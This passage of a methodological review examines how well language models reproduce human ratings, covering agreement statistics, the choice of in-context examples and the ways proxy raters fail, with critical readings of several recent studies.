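The models did worst on safety. When they judged chatbot replies, they tended to answer "unsafe" or "unsure" rather than "safe", so their kappa with people was below zero. On 3,701 medical questions and answers, all six models had a kappa of about zero. Bavaresco and colleagues attribute this partly to models refusing to give a rating, because the researchers replaced each unusable answer with a random one. Refusals may explain the result for GPT-4o, which gave usable answers only 35% of the time, but they can't explain Llama 3.1 70B's kappa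 of −0.03, because 96% of its answers were usable. Another possible cause is confusion over the labels, which van den Burg and colleagues also found on medical questions.

#### Experts, non-experts and machine-written text

No model was best at judging every quality. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 came closest to human ratings of verbosity and of whether a reply fits a conversation, while the two Mixtral models came closest on coherence and factual consistency. None of the models came close to human ratings of how engaging a reply was.

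On rating scales, every model correlated better with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features of a text, which models also pick up, while experts apply stricter standards. Every model also matched people better on human-written text than on machine-written text, which the team takes as a sign that models favour machine-written text.

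Both comparisons are across datasets, so the tasks differ as well. The two sets of conversational replies, on which GPT-4o did well, are human-written and have non-expert ratings, while the translations are machine-written and have expert ratings. The same few datasets can therefore produce both patterns, whatever the real cause. A fairer test uses 350 chatbot conversations that both experts and crowd workers rated for safety. GPT-4o's kappa was −0.20 with the experts and −0.22 with the crowd workers. There is no sign of an expertise effect here, but agreement was so poor that one would be hard to detect.

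### Metaphors and the senses

The human ratings in *Can GPT replace human raters?* came from university students, who had rated a total of 687 English and Italian metaphors, such as "Sarcasm is a knife". They rated how comprehensible a metaphor was, how familiar it was, or how easily it called up a mental image (imageability). The table shows the Spearman correlations between the models' ratings and the students' average ratings.

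| Criterion | Language | Metaphors | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | English | 48 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Familiarity | English | 170 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Familiarity | Italian | 469 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Imageability | English | 50 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Imageability | Italian | 128 | 0.38 | 0.65 |

The newer model matched human ratings much better than the older one in Italian, but slightly worse on two of the three English criteria. Both models did best on comprehensibility. They can't have memorised those ratings, because the ratings were not online when OpenAI collected the training data. Both did worse on the English ratings for familiarity and imageability, although those were online.

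The researchers expected models to do worse on metaphors that draw on the senses. GPT-4o's familiarity ratings correlated with people's at 0.77 for metaphors about mental traits ("Parents are shields") and 0.60 for those about physical ones ("Some singers are nightingales"). The correlation was also higher for motion than for sound (0.71 and 0.56), and higher for objects than for body parts (0.71 and 0.65). Each group has only 32 to 62 metaphors, so any one of these gaps could be due to chance, but all three are in the expected direction.

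The researchers also tested whether the models' ratings could replace human ratings in later experiments. People recognise familiar metaphors faster, and GPT-4o's familiarity ratings predicted their response times almost as well as the students' ratings did. The students' imageability ratings of the Italian metaphors predicted the strength of an electrical brain response to them, but no model's imageability ratings did, even though GPT-4o's had a correlation of 0.65 with the students'.

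### Predicting a user's own rating

A conversation with a chatbot is harder for an outsider to rate, because the participant knows things that the transcript leaves out. In Guo, Ji and colleagues (2025), *Research-Oriented Human-Centric Evaluation for Foundation Models*, 82 current and former postgraduates each worked on research tasks with a chatbot in 20-minute sessions. After each session, they rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, such as accuracy, depth and naturalness, producing ratings for 604 sessions. The team normalised the ratings, sorted them into low, medium and high, and asked ten models to predict the level from the record of the conversation.

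GPT-5.2 did best, with an average accuracy of 51.5% and a range from 34.0% for the reliability of the information to 57.6% for how promptly the chatbot replied. Its nine accuracies are all multiples of 1/144, which suggests that it rated 144 sessions rather than all 604. If so, each accuracy has a standard error of about four percentage points.

Guo and colleagues compare these figures with 33.3%, the accuracy of random guessing among three levels. Always choosing the most common level would be a tougher baseline, but they don't report how many ratings fell into each level. The original ratings averaged about 4 out of 5, so they may have been spread unevenly across the levels. If half the ratings were in one level, always choosing it would give an accuracy of 50%, nearly as high as GPT-5.2's average.

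GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o both had their highest accuracy on promptness, even though a transcript contains little information about how quickly a chatbot replied. Both scored exactly 57.6%, which is what we would expect if both models gave nearly every session the same level and 57.6% of users had chosen that level.

Guo and colleagues conclude that models can't yet replace human assessment. Their experiment shows that models are poor at predicting how a user felt about a conversation. But to compare models with human raters, it would also have to measure how well a second person predicts the user's feelings from the same transcript, and that person might also do poorly.

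### Yes-or-no questions about safety

Safety researchers often ask about one behaviour at a time instead of using rating scales. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) examines how chatbots reply to people with psychosis, who may have delusions or hallucinations. The researchers turned published case descriptions into 16 user messages and collected replies from four chatbots. Two people each answered seven yes-or-no questions about each of the 64 replies, for a total of 448 judgements per person. Clinicians helped write the questions, but the raters had no clinical training.

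The raters had a kappa of 0.80 with each other and settled their disagreements by discussion to create the reference answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a kappa of 0.75 with these answers, a small Qwen model 0.68 and Kimi K2 0.56. The majority vote of the three models had a kappa of 0.74.

The majority vote's kappa varied widely by question. It was 0.97 for whether a reply failed to suggest professional help, which a reader can check by looking for the suggestion, but 0.34 for whether a reply encouraged or embellished a delusion. Some cases of encouragement are clear, as when a user described being hunted by forces that looked like green shadows and Llama suggested creating a protective barrier against them. In other cases, it is harder to tell encouragement from sympathy. Each question covered only 64 replies, so a few different answers could change these figures considerably.

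Gemini's kappa of 0.75 measures its agreement with the answers two people settled on together, while the human kappa of 0.80 measures how well those two people agreed when rating independently. The two figures therefore aren't comparable. If each person's rating had been adopted in half of the disagreements, each would have a kappa of about 0.90 with the final answers. The gap between Gemini and a typical rater was thus larger than the difference between the published figures.

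Other safety researchers report a closer match. In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025), three models checked chatbot messages for 13 human-like behaviours, such as claiming to have a body. The prompt defined each behaviour and gave an example of a message that did not show it. The models agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another, and sometimes better.

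*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to check the replies of 26 models for nine undesirable behaviours, including flattery and claims to have emotions. Replacing it with GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed the ranking of the 26 models (Spearman correlation of at least 0.96). This is agreement between models about which systems are better, which is easier to achieve than agreement with people about single replies.

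### Do models now match or exceed human agreement?

Some researchers claim that well-prompted models reach or exceed human agreement even on subjective criteria. This could mean that models agree with people as closely as people agree with one another, or only that models agree with one another more than people do.

In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used judges from five model families to rate how well 49 models give emotional support, for example whether a model refrains from offering advice when it should. Agreement among the judges reached about 0.84 when the team combined all five. They describe this as "at or above the human inter-rater ceiling" of about 0.45.

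Agreement with people was much lower. On real support conversations from the ESConv dataset, the judges' scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.40 with human ratings. That figure is too high because its simple formula mishandles ties, and many of the human ratings were tied at the top of the scale. Kendall's correlation, corrected for ties, was only 0.15. The human ratings were also a poor test, since the people giving support rated their own conversations and did not use the judges' criteria. Huang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they still need human ratings on the same criteria.

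The claim is therefore believable for narrow questions with clear definitions, such as those in Ibrahim and colleagues' study. On broader criteria, an apparent match with human raters can disappear under a fair comparison, as it did for GPT-5 on the more subjective tasks in Morabito and colleagues' study.

### What predicts a good match?

Models tend to match human ratings most closely when a rater can find the answer in the text. They did well on whether a reply mentions professional help or a summary fits its article, and badly on how engaging a reply is or how vividly a metaphor calls up an image. Strong agreement between people also helps, because it gives the model a stable target. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, models came closer to people on sentiment than on toxicity, where people agreed less. Even when people agree, models may not match them. The experts in Bavaresco and colleagues'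 data agreed perfectly on which logical arguments were sound, but GPT-4o's kappa with them was only 0.42.

The range of quality among the items matters as much as the criterion. On all 1,783 essays about computers, Llama 2's correlations with the two human graders were 0.59 and 0.58. Kundu and Barbosa also picked 100 of these essays, 20 for each score from 2 to 6, which made very good and very bad essays much more common. With the same model and no rated examples in the prompt, the correlations rose to 0.79 and 0.80. Similarly, GPT models' comprehensibility ratings had a correlation with people's above 0.96 for plainly literal and plainly nonsensical sentences, compared with 0.69 to 0.79 for metaphors. The match is therefore likely to be weaker for a batch of similar texts than in a study with more varied ones.

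Models also agree more closely with humans when a text's surface features reflect its quality. One of the JUDGE-BENCH datasets asks which of two answers follows an instruction. On ordinary pairs, agreement with experts (kappa) was 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.54 for Mixtral 8x7B. On pairs in which the wrong answer was designed to mislead a model, it fell to 0.58 for GPT-4o and 0.06 for Mixtral.

A model's age and size are less reliable guides to how closely it will match human ratings. In Guo and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 predicted users' ratings with an average accuracy of 51.5%, compared with 42.4% for GPT-4o. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, reached 41.7%, higher than several newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash at 36.5%. In one JUDGE-BENCH dataset of news summaries, ratings from the open model Mixtral 8x22B had a correlation of 0.54 with human ratings, compared with 0.35 for GPT-4o.

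## Which examples should the prompt contain?

Researchers can choose which rated items a model sees before it gives a score. The sample prompt for the camera explanation contained one in-context example: "It is bread so the kitchen is what she has it for", with a score of 2. This example shows what clarity means in the task, because the sentence has no spelling mistakes and still scores badly. It also shows how strict the raters are, since more generous people might have given it a 4. If only one person gave the score, it also reflects that person's taste.

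Examples can also mislead a model. Language models tend to continue patterns, so a model whose only example has a score of 2 may become more likely to answer 2, whatever the new explanation is like. Several examples with scores of 6 and 7 can bias it toward high scores. Order can matter too, for example if the last example has the most influence. *ALLURE* (Hasanbeig, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work which found that the format of the prompt, the choice of examples and their order could move a model's accuracy from near chance to near the best results of the time.

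### Six selection rules

Suppose a prompt has room for two examples, and the researcher can choose from six explanations that five people have rated for clarity.

| Explanation | Ratings | Mean | Similarity to the camera explanation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 1.37 |
| B | 1, 1, 2, 5, 6 | 3.0 | 0.35 | 1.92 |
| C | 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 | 4.2 | 0.62 | 2.32 |
| D | 5, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5.8 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
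| E | 4, 6, 6, 7, 7 | 6.0 | 0.74 | 1.52 |
| F | 6, 6, 7, 7, 7 | 6.6 | 0.20 | 0.97 |

Entropy measures disagreement. If *p* is the share of raters who chose a score, entropy is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, summed over the scores. It is zero when everyone agrees and rises as the raters spread over more scores.

- Random selection draws two explanations from the pool, and every pair is equally likely.
- One example per scale point would take an explanation for each score from 1 to 7. With room for only two, the researcher can take one from each end, such as A and F.
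- The nearest-text rule takes the explanations most similar to the one the model has to rate, here D and E. Each new item therefore gets its own examples.
- The highest-disagreement rule takes C and B, the two with the highest entropy.
- Similarity followed by disagreement first makes a shortlist of the most similar explanations, say C, D and E. It then takes the two on the shortlist with the highest entropy, C and E.
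- Clustering by score profile suits items with scores on several criteria. An algorithm called k-means groups items with similar sets of scores, and the researcher takes one item from each group. The prompt might then show an explanation that is clear but uninformative as well as one that is both clear and informative. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) uses this rule for short stories.

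Researchers usually measure text similarity in one of two ways. BM25, a formula from search engines, counts the words that two texts share and gives rare words more weight. An embedding model instead turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

The nearest-text rule can easily produce an unbalanced prompt. D and E have mean ratings of 5.8 and 6.0, so the prompt would contain no example of a bad explanation. The disagreement rule has a different weakness on rating scales, because entropy ignores the distance between scores. It ranks C above B, even though B's ratings are more spread out (a standard deviation of 2.3 against 1.9). Standard deviation is better for scales, though entropy works well for yes-or-no labels.

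Examples can also be similar in more than wording. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026), a study of models that judge whether documents answer a search query, cites a recommendation to use many examples from the same query as the document to be judged. The recommendation comes from a comparison of seven selection rules with one small Llama model. For essays, this would mean using other essays on the same question. But this approach requires human ratings for every query, which *LLMs as Assessors* calls impractical for a large collection, so its first experiments use random examples.

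### Similar examples improve comparisons but not scores

Huang and colleagues tested the nearest-text rule on GPT-3.5 with 300 explanations, 100 from each of three datasets. These covered whether one sentence follows from another, whether a political claim is true, and why a post is implicitly hateful. Trained graduate students rated the explanations for informativeness and clarity to provide the reference scores. The students agreed with each other (alpha = 0.721) far more than the Mechanical Turk workers whose ratings the team had discarded. The ratings took the students 30 hours and GPT-3.5 two hours.

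In the main experiment, every prompt contained the same examples of high-scoring and low-scoring explanations. Across the three datasets and two criteria, the Pearson correlation between GPT-3.5's scores and the students' was between 0.64 and 0.89. The team then sorted the scores into two, three or seven categories and used the F1 score to measure how well the model chose the right one. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is lower when the model puts items in a category where they don't belong or misses items that do belong there. The table shows averages over the six combinations of dataset and criterion.

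| Categories | GPT-3.5 | Always choosing the most common category |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Three | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Seven | 0.50 | 0.27 |

A coarse scale makes agreement look better without showing that the model is a better rater. Huang and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 performs well only on coarse scales, and its F1 score does fall steeply as categories are added. But so does the score of a baseline that always gives the most common answer, and GPT-3.5's lead over this baseline grows from about 0.1 with two categories to more than 0.2 with seven. On the two-way task for the clarity of the hate-speech explanations, always answering "high" even scored slightly better than GPT-3.5 (0.96 against 0.95).

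To test the nearest-text rule, the team used half of each dataset as a pool of examples and the other half as test items. For each test item, an embedding model found the most similar explanation in the pool, and this explanation and its scores replaced the fixed examples.

The effect of similar examples depended on the type of judgement. When GPT-3.5 scored single explanations from 1 to 7, similar examples increased its typical error (root mean squared error) for all six combinations of dataset and criterion, from an average of 1.26 points to 1.55. Its F1 score fell for informativeness in all three datasets, but for clarity it rose in two and stayed the same in the third. When GPT-3.5 judged which of two explanations was better, or whether they were equal, similar examples raised its F1 score by an average of 5.13 points out of 100 for informativeness and 14.50 for clarity.

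Similar examples made the scores worse, which the abstract leaves out when it claims that they improve the match with human ratings. They improved the comparisons, but mostly for explanations of political claims. For the other two kinds of explanation, they made comparisons of informativeness worse.

A plausible reason for the split is that the fixed examples showed both ends of the scale, while a single similar example shows only one level. Scoring an explanation depends on what counts as a 2 or a 6, but choosing the better of two explanations does not.

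But the evidence for any effect on the scores is weak. With the fixed examples, the seven-way F1 score averaged 0.50 on all the explanations but only 0.32 on the half that served as test items. If the split alone caused this drop, the model would have needed a score of nearly 0.7 on the other half. Either results from 50 explanations per dataset are very unstable or something else changed between the experiments. The study also compared only two ways of choosing examples, with no zero-shot prompt, so it can't show whether examples help at all.

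### Do examples help a model reproduce disagreement?

*Bridging the Gap* (Muscato, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether examples help a model predict the distribution of human opinions. It used four small open models, including Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B, on three datasets in which people had judged whether a text was hateful, offensive or abusive. Each few-shot prompt contained two examples, one of each class.

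When models had to give a soft label, such as 70% "no" and 30% "yes", adding examples to the prompt often made the answer worse. The table shows the best model for each kind of prompt, so the models may differ. Lower cross-entropy is better, because it is high when a model gives a low probability to an answer that many people chose.

| Texts | Items on which all raters agreed | Cross-entropy, zero-shot | Cross-entropy, few-shot | Majority label correct, zero-shot | Majority label correct, few-shot |
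|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets about Brexit | 69% | 0.52 | 0.97 | 70% | 83% |
| Tweets about Covid-19, Black Lives Matter and the 2020 US election | 42% | 0.32 | 1.25 | 75% | 50% |
| Conversations with chatbots | 86% | 0.42 | 0.39 | 73% | 77% |

Examples helped slightly on the chatbot conversations, where people rarely disagreed, and hurt most on the tweets with the most disagreement. On the Brexit tweets, the best few-shot model predicted the majority label more often than the best zero-shot model, but its predictions matched the spread of opinion less closely, so a researcher who checked only the majority label would have concluded that the examples helped.

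The models also used very few distributions. They kept returning splits such as 90/10 and 80/20 when asked for soft labels without examples. They often predicted the same vote for every rater when asked for individual votes.

A better method was to ask for a yes or no and use the model's probabilities for the two answers as the soft label. Muscato and colleagues tested four versions of this prompt, varying whether it asked the model to consider different perspectives and whether it told the model to act as an expert. On the two sets of tweets, adding examples brought DeepSeek's probabilities closer to the human shares in six of the eight combinations of prompt and dataset. But the best prompt without examples matched the best prompt with examples on the Brexit tweets and beat it on the other set. This suggests that examples can make up for a weak instruction but add little to a good one.

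For choosing examples, BM25 worked better than embedding models. Choosing by similarity and then by disagreement worked best for soft labels and about as well as similarity alone for yes-or-no answers. Muscato and colleagues report, without giving figures, that choosing by disagreement alone gave inconsistent results, perhaps because the most disputed texts are too ambiguous to show a pattern.

They also compared a random order with an order from least to most disputed, on the theory that a model should see easy cases first. DeepSeek's distance from the human shares (Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match) changed by at most 0.02. That is weak evidence that order doesn't matter, since two examples can appear in only two orders, while ten can appear in more than 3.6 million.

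### Examples from a single rater

If people disagree about a criterion, examples from several of them may contradict one another. Merx, Vylomova and Kurniawan therefore had a model imitate one person at a time in *Generating bilingual example sentences with large language models as lexicography assistants* (2024). Two native speakers each of French, Indonesian and Tetun (a language of Timor-Leste) rated 100 sentence pairs for a bilingual dictionary on a scale of 1 to 5. Agreement between their overall ratings, measured by alpha, was 0.53 for Tetun, 0.14 for French and −0.09 for Indonesian.

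For each person, the team drew ten rated pairs at random as examples and tested the model on the other 90. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro write a short explanation of each of the ten ratings, based on the person's comments and more detailed scores, and included these explanations in the prompt with the examples. The model's ratings correlated with the person's at 0.54 and 0.38 for the French raters, 0.33 and 0.29 for the Indonesian raters, and 0.39 and 0.42 for the Tetun raters. With only 90 test pairs, each correlation is uncertain by about ±0.2.

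Merx and colleagues conclude that the examples taught Gemini each person's preferences, but they had no zero-shot baseline, so Gemini might have reached the same correlations just by recognising good sentences. The best check would be to swap the examples between raters. If Gemini predicts the second French rater's scores as well from the first rater's examples as from the second rater's own, it has not learned anyone's personal taste.

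The study would also need to report bias to show whether the examples taught the model how strict each person was. The two Indonesian raters, for instance, gave average scores of 4.09 and 4.73.

Researchers can build a soft label by having a model predict each rater's score and counting the predictions. According to *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), an overview of a competition on predicting human disagreement, two teams did this with in-context examples. One also trained its model on more than 40 datasets with human disagreement and gave it demographic details about the annotators. The other team's paper, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), suggests that choosing examples by their labels helped most with numerical ratings, but calls the results not fully conclusive. This gives some support for choosing examples that cover the scale, at least when the model is imitating one person.

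### Are more examples better?

The models of 2023 could take in only a few long examples, but newer ones can process hundreds. *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o with up to 512. The model rated another model's answers to school maths problems from 1 to 10. Without examples, nearly half of its ratings changed when the researchers ran it again. Its ratings became more consistent with more examples, although the improvement stopped before 512. Adding more problems and answers without ratings had almost no effect.

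These results concern repeatability, not agreement with people. The ratings in the examples came from GPT-4o itself, so the examples led it to rate as it had before. To measure quality, Song and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the evaluations it made with and without examples, and it judged those made with many examples to be better. No person rated the answers, and the study did not check the ratings against the problems' known solutions. Long prompts also require more computation, because the model processes the examples for every item. A prompt with 128 examples was about 70 times as long as a prompt with one.

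*Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) reports that more human-labelled examples usually help a model choose the right category, in tasks that included detecting toxic comments. A model that gives its answers a probability of 90% should also be right 90% of the time, but adding examples sometimes widened the gap between confidence and accuracy. Anyone who uses probability-weighted scores should therefore check them again after changing the number of examples.

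Dhar and colleagues use the examples to correct the model's overconfidence. The model's probabilities just before each example's label show what it would have answered. Comparing these predictions with the human labels shows how overconfident the model is, and a small program uses the comparison to adjust its confidence on the new item. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with random examples, this reduced the average gap from 12.2 to 4.5 percentage points. The adjusted figure still measures confidence and is not a soft label.

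### Showing the model its past mistakes

ALLURE, the method Hasanbeig and colleagues propose, chooses examples that the model has already got wrong:

1. The model rates items that already have a reference label.
2. A program finds the items on which the model's label is wrong.
3. Each of these items becomes an example with the correct label.
4. A person checks the example before it goes into the prompt.

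In the first experiment, GPT-4 marked 504 answers to planning puzzles as right or wrong. Performance dipped as the number of examples grew to about 30, then improved at 45. The kind of mistake shown in the examples mattered more than the number of examples. GPT-4 made 19 errors with all the examples. It made 62 when the prompt left out examples of wrong answers it had marked right because they included keywords from the question, but only 23 when the prompt left out examples of long, rambling answers. The paper doesn't describe a separate test set, so the prompt may have contained corrections for some of the answers GPT-4 then marked.

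These puzzles have correct answers. The second experiment came closer to a subjective criterion, because GPT-4 had to predict whether people had rated a news summary as factually consistent with its article. Giving it four or more examples improved its accuracy on summaries from all four systems tested.

This method would be riskier for a criterion such as empathy. The items with the largest gaps between the model's scores and the reference scores will tend to be those whose few raters had unusual opinions, and the prompt would present those raters' scores to the model as corrections. Collecting a few more human ratings for each candidate example would reduce this risk.

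### Turning examples into criteria

Rated items can also help without appearing in the final prompt. In *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-4 small sets of texts with human scores and asked it to infer the raters' criteria. For summaries, this produced 60 drafts of the criteria from different sets of examples. The method, AutoCalibrate, keeps the drafts that lead GPT-4 to give scores that correlate best with the human ones. It then shows GPT-4 some texts where the scores didn't match and asks it to revise the drafts. The best version becomes part of the rating prompt.

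For example, GPT-4's first criteria for the fluency of news summaries covered errors, vocabulary and tone. After being given cases where its scores differed from the experts', it added that a summary should have the right format and not be a list of bullet points. The correlation between its scores and the experts' rose from 0.62 to 0.64. The format rule may reflect an unwritten preference of the experts, and few people would guess it from the word "fluency".

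AutoCalibrate had higher average correlations with human scores than the same prompt without criteria. The comparison covered two datasets of summaries, two of sentences generated from data, and two of summaries with possible factual errors.

| Task | GPT-4 without criteria | AutoCalibrate |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries (NewsRoom) | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Summaries (SummEval) | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Sentences generated from data | 0.34 | 0.38 |
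| Factual errors in summaries | 0.64 | 0.70 |

Some of this gain would probably come from any sensible criteria, since Murugadoss and colleagues also got better results by naming and describing the criterion. A fairer comparison would be with criteria that a person wrote in a few minutes. Liu, Yang and colleagues chose the winning criteria by their correlation with human scores and don't describe a separate test set, so with dozens of candidates, the winner may have scored highest partly by luck.

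The method still has practical advantages. Researchers can read and correct the criteria, which is harder to do with whatever a model picks up from ten examples. The number of examples used to write the criteria made little difference, and 8 to 12 were enough on every task.

### Why do the results conflict?

Van den Burg and colleagues found almost no average gain from adding one example per category, but the study behind the alternative annotator test found gains on most of its datasets. Examples did not help GPT-4 on MT-Bench. These results are easier to reconcile if an example helps only when it gives the model information it lacks.

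How much examples help depends on what the instructions leave out. If the instructions only request a toxicity score, an example can show what a 4 means. Examples may add little when the instructions already describe every point on the scale. Muscato and colleagues' results with DeepSeek fit this explanation. So does Vaugrante and Hagendorff's finding that longer prompts did not improve results on sentiment, since people largely agree about what makes a sentence positive. Examples should help more when the raters follow an unwritten convention, such as giving lower scores for bullet points.

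The effect of examples also depends on the type of model. *MedUPS* (2026), a study of rare medical cases, found that five examples made reasoning models worse at diagnosis. The examples contained answers without any reasoning, which probably led the models to reason less before answering, and the effect was largest for models that reasoned the most without examples. In-context examples for ratings usually have the same form, a text followed by a bare number. Diagnosis has a right answer and may depend more on long reasoning than rating a joke does, so the result may not apply to ratings. It is still a good reason to test examples with and without explanations on a reasoning model. There appears to be no clean test of this on subjective criteria with the strongest models of 2026.

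A rule for choosing examples that works for one type of judgement can fail for another. When the model compares two texts, examples similar to those texts are worth trying. When it scores texts on a scale, examples that cover the low, middle and high points are a safer start because they make an unbalanced prompt less likely.

### A fair test of examples

A fair test of whether examples help needs a zero-shot baseline with the same instructions. *UDHRBench* (2026), which asks models whether chatbot answers are in line with human rights, compares a minimal zero-shot prompt, a detailed zero-shot prompt and a prompt with four examples. If the prompt with examples were compared only with the minimal one, an improvement that better instructions could have produced might be credited to the examples. However, the main comparison leaves out answers that people labelled "partially aligned", and examples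 might matter most for these borderline cases.

The examples must also come from a pool separate from the test items. If a test item appears in the prompt with its human score, the model only has to copy the score. Related items, such as several summaries of one article, should all go in the pool or all go in the test, as in Maia Polo and colleagues' test of Bridge. They can be split if the researcher will also have ratings for other summaries of the same article when the model is in actual use.

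A different random draw of examples might give a different result, so researchers should repeat the test with several draws and report the range of results as well as the average. If the prompt contains more than a few examples, they should do the same with different orders.

The choice of rule and the number of examples should not depend on the test items. With 50 test items and a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. A researcher who tries six rules and reports the best one may therefore find an improvement of several points even if all six are equally good. The researcher can instead choose the rule using part of the pool, then measure its accuracy on the test items.

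## Where do proxy raters fail?

### Good results on old texts, poor results on new ones

A proxy rater that does well on held-out texts can still fail on the next batch, because the new texts differ from the ones that people rated. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* describes a study that ran into this problem. The study tested whether reasoning models write stories with more psychological depth, which covers authenticity, empathy, engagement, narrative complexity and the power to provoke emotion. Its proxy rater was built with 97 older stories that people had scored from 1 to 5 on these five qualities. A fifth of the stories supplied the in-context examples. The rest were used to compare six combinations of model and prompt, and the combination that best matched human scores on each quality was then used to rate that quality.

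The ensemble had an average rank correlation of 0.644 with human ratings, compared with 0.606 for the best single combination. The researchers acknowledge that 0.644 is probably too high, because they chose the combinations and tested the ensemble on the same stories.

They then collected 60 pairs of new stories. Each pair had one story by a reasoning model and one by a non-reasoning model, both written from the same premise. Seven students of English and psychology read every pair without knowing which model wrote which story, and chose the story they preferred. The ensemble scored each story separately, and the one with the higher average score won.

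| Pairs | Human votes for the reasoning model | Pairs won by the reasoning model in the ensemble's scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-4o (20) | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 with more reasoning and GPT-4o (20) | 62.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 (20) | 42.9% | 95% |
| All 60 | 55.2% | 98.3% |

The two columns count different things, which exaggerates the contrast. If 55% of readers had preferred the reasoning model's story in every pair, a rater that always sided with the majority would have chosen it every time. But the ensemble agreed with the majority of readers on only 30% of the DeepSeek pairs. Since it chose R1 in 19 of the 20 pairs, most readers must have preferred V3 in 13 to 15 of them.

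The ensemble's margins were also small. R1's stories led by an average of 0.21 points on the five-point scale and GPT-5's by about 0.5. The verdict was nearly unanimous because every lead counted as a win, however small.

Sentence length may explain part of the preference. GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's, and across all 120 stories, the ensemble's engagement scores fell as sentences got longer (a correlation of −0.70). Readers also gave a reasoning model more votes when its sentences were shorter than the other model's (−0.59). But R1 and V3 wrote sentences of almost the same length, so something else must explain the ensemble's preference for R1. Familiarity is an unlikely cause, because in all 60 pairs the reasoning model's story was harder to predict for Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models in the ensemble.

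The older stories included work by people and by weak models from 2023, so their quality varied widely. A rater can learn from such a set to tell good stories from terrible ones and still be unable to choose between two competent ones. Researchers can check for this by having people rate a sample of texts from the systems they want to compare.

One objection is that the readers hardly agreed with one another, so there was no clear standard for judging the ensemble. Their alpha was 0.070, and two readers made the same choice only 53.9% of the time, when chance would give about 50%. With so little agreement, the study can't establish which models write better stories, and the readers' majority choice on a single pair means little.

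The readers do not seem to have been careless, however. For six of the seven, the overall choice tended to match their choice on at least one of the five qualities (kappa of 0.47 to 0.83), and different readers weighted different qualities. If readers are divided for reasons like these, a near-unanimous verdict from the ensemble misrepresents their opinion. The ensemble also failed on a pair where all seven readers preferred V3's story and it preferred R1's.

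### Models that agree with one another but not with people

When used alone, every combination in the story ensemble favoured the reasoning models. Without human ratings, this consistency could have been mistaken for confirmation. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) tested whether agreement between models is evidence of agreement with people. They used 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people and five models, including GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, rated each answer. The table shows the average correlation between two individual raters.

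| Criterion | Two people | Two models | A model and a person | Model–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations (made-up information) | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 | 66% |

On the last two criteria, the models agreed with one another about as well as people did, but they agreed much less with people. Some of that gap may come from what the models don't know about daily life in India. Mukherjee and colleagues call these two criteria subjective, and they call task quality objective because a rater can check its requirements. Calling hallucinations subjective is questionable, since outside evidence can often show whether a claim is made up.

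The geometric part of the study treats each rater's scores as an arrow. Its direction depends on which texts the rater scored above or below their own average, and its length depends on how widely the scores are spread. If *r* is the correlation between two raters, the angle *θ* between their arrows is given by

cos *θ* = |*r*|

An angle of 0° means the scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 90° means they are unrelated. Raters A and B from the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.93, would be about 22° apart. Two models' arrows can be close to each other but far from the human arrow.

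To compare models and people fairly, Mukherjee and colleagues left out one person at a time. They then measured the angle from that person, and from each model, to the average of the other two people. On task quality, the models were 60.7° away, versus 56.4° for the left-out person. The gap was wider for linguistic acceptability (75.4° versus 64.4°) and hallucinations (73.1° versus 63.8°).

Averaging several models cancels the errors peculiar to each one but not the errors they share. Mukherjee and colleagues emphasise that even an unlimited number of similar models would have a lower correlation than the left-out person on the two subjective criteria. But their figures also show that averaging helps a lot. The angles they report convert to correlations of about 0.25 for a single model on linguistic acceptability, 0.38 for the average of five models and 0.43 for the left-out person. For hallucinations,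 the correlations were 0.29, 0.41 and 0.44. Comparing five models with one person favours the models, since an average of five people would also do better than one person.

The results were worse on a second dataset, of answers to health questions in three of the languages. Fourteen models had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings and 0.18 with one another. The dataset does not record which person gave which rating, so nobody can tell how well people agreed with one another. When the team trained three models on human ratings, the spread of the models' scores grew from 0.32 to 1.08 times the human spread, but their correlation with the human ratings rose only from 0.08 to 0.13.

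### Whose ratings does a model resemble?

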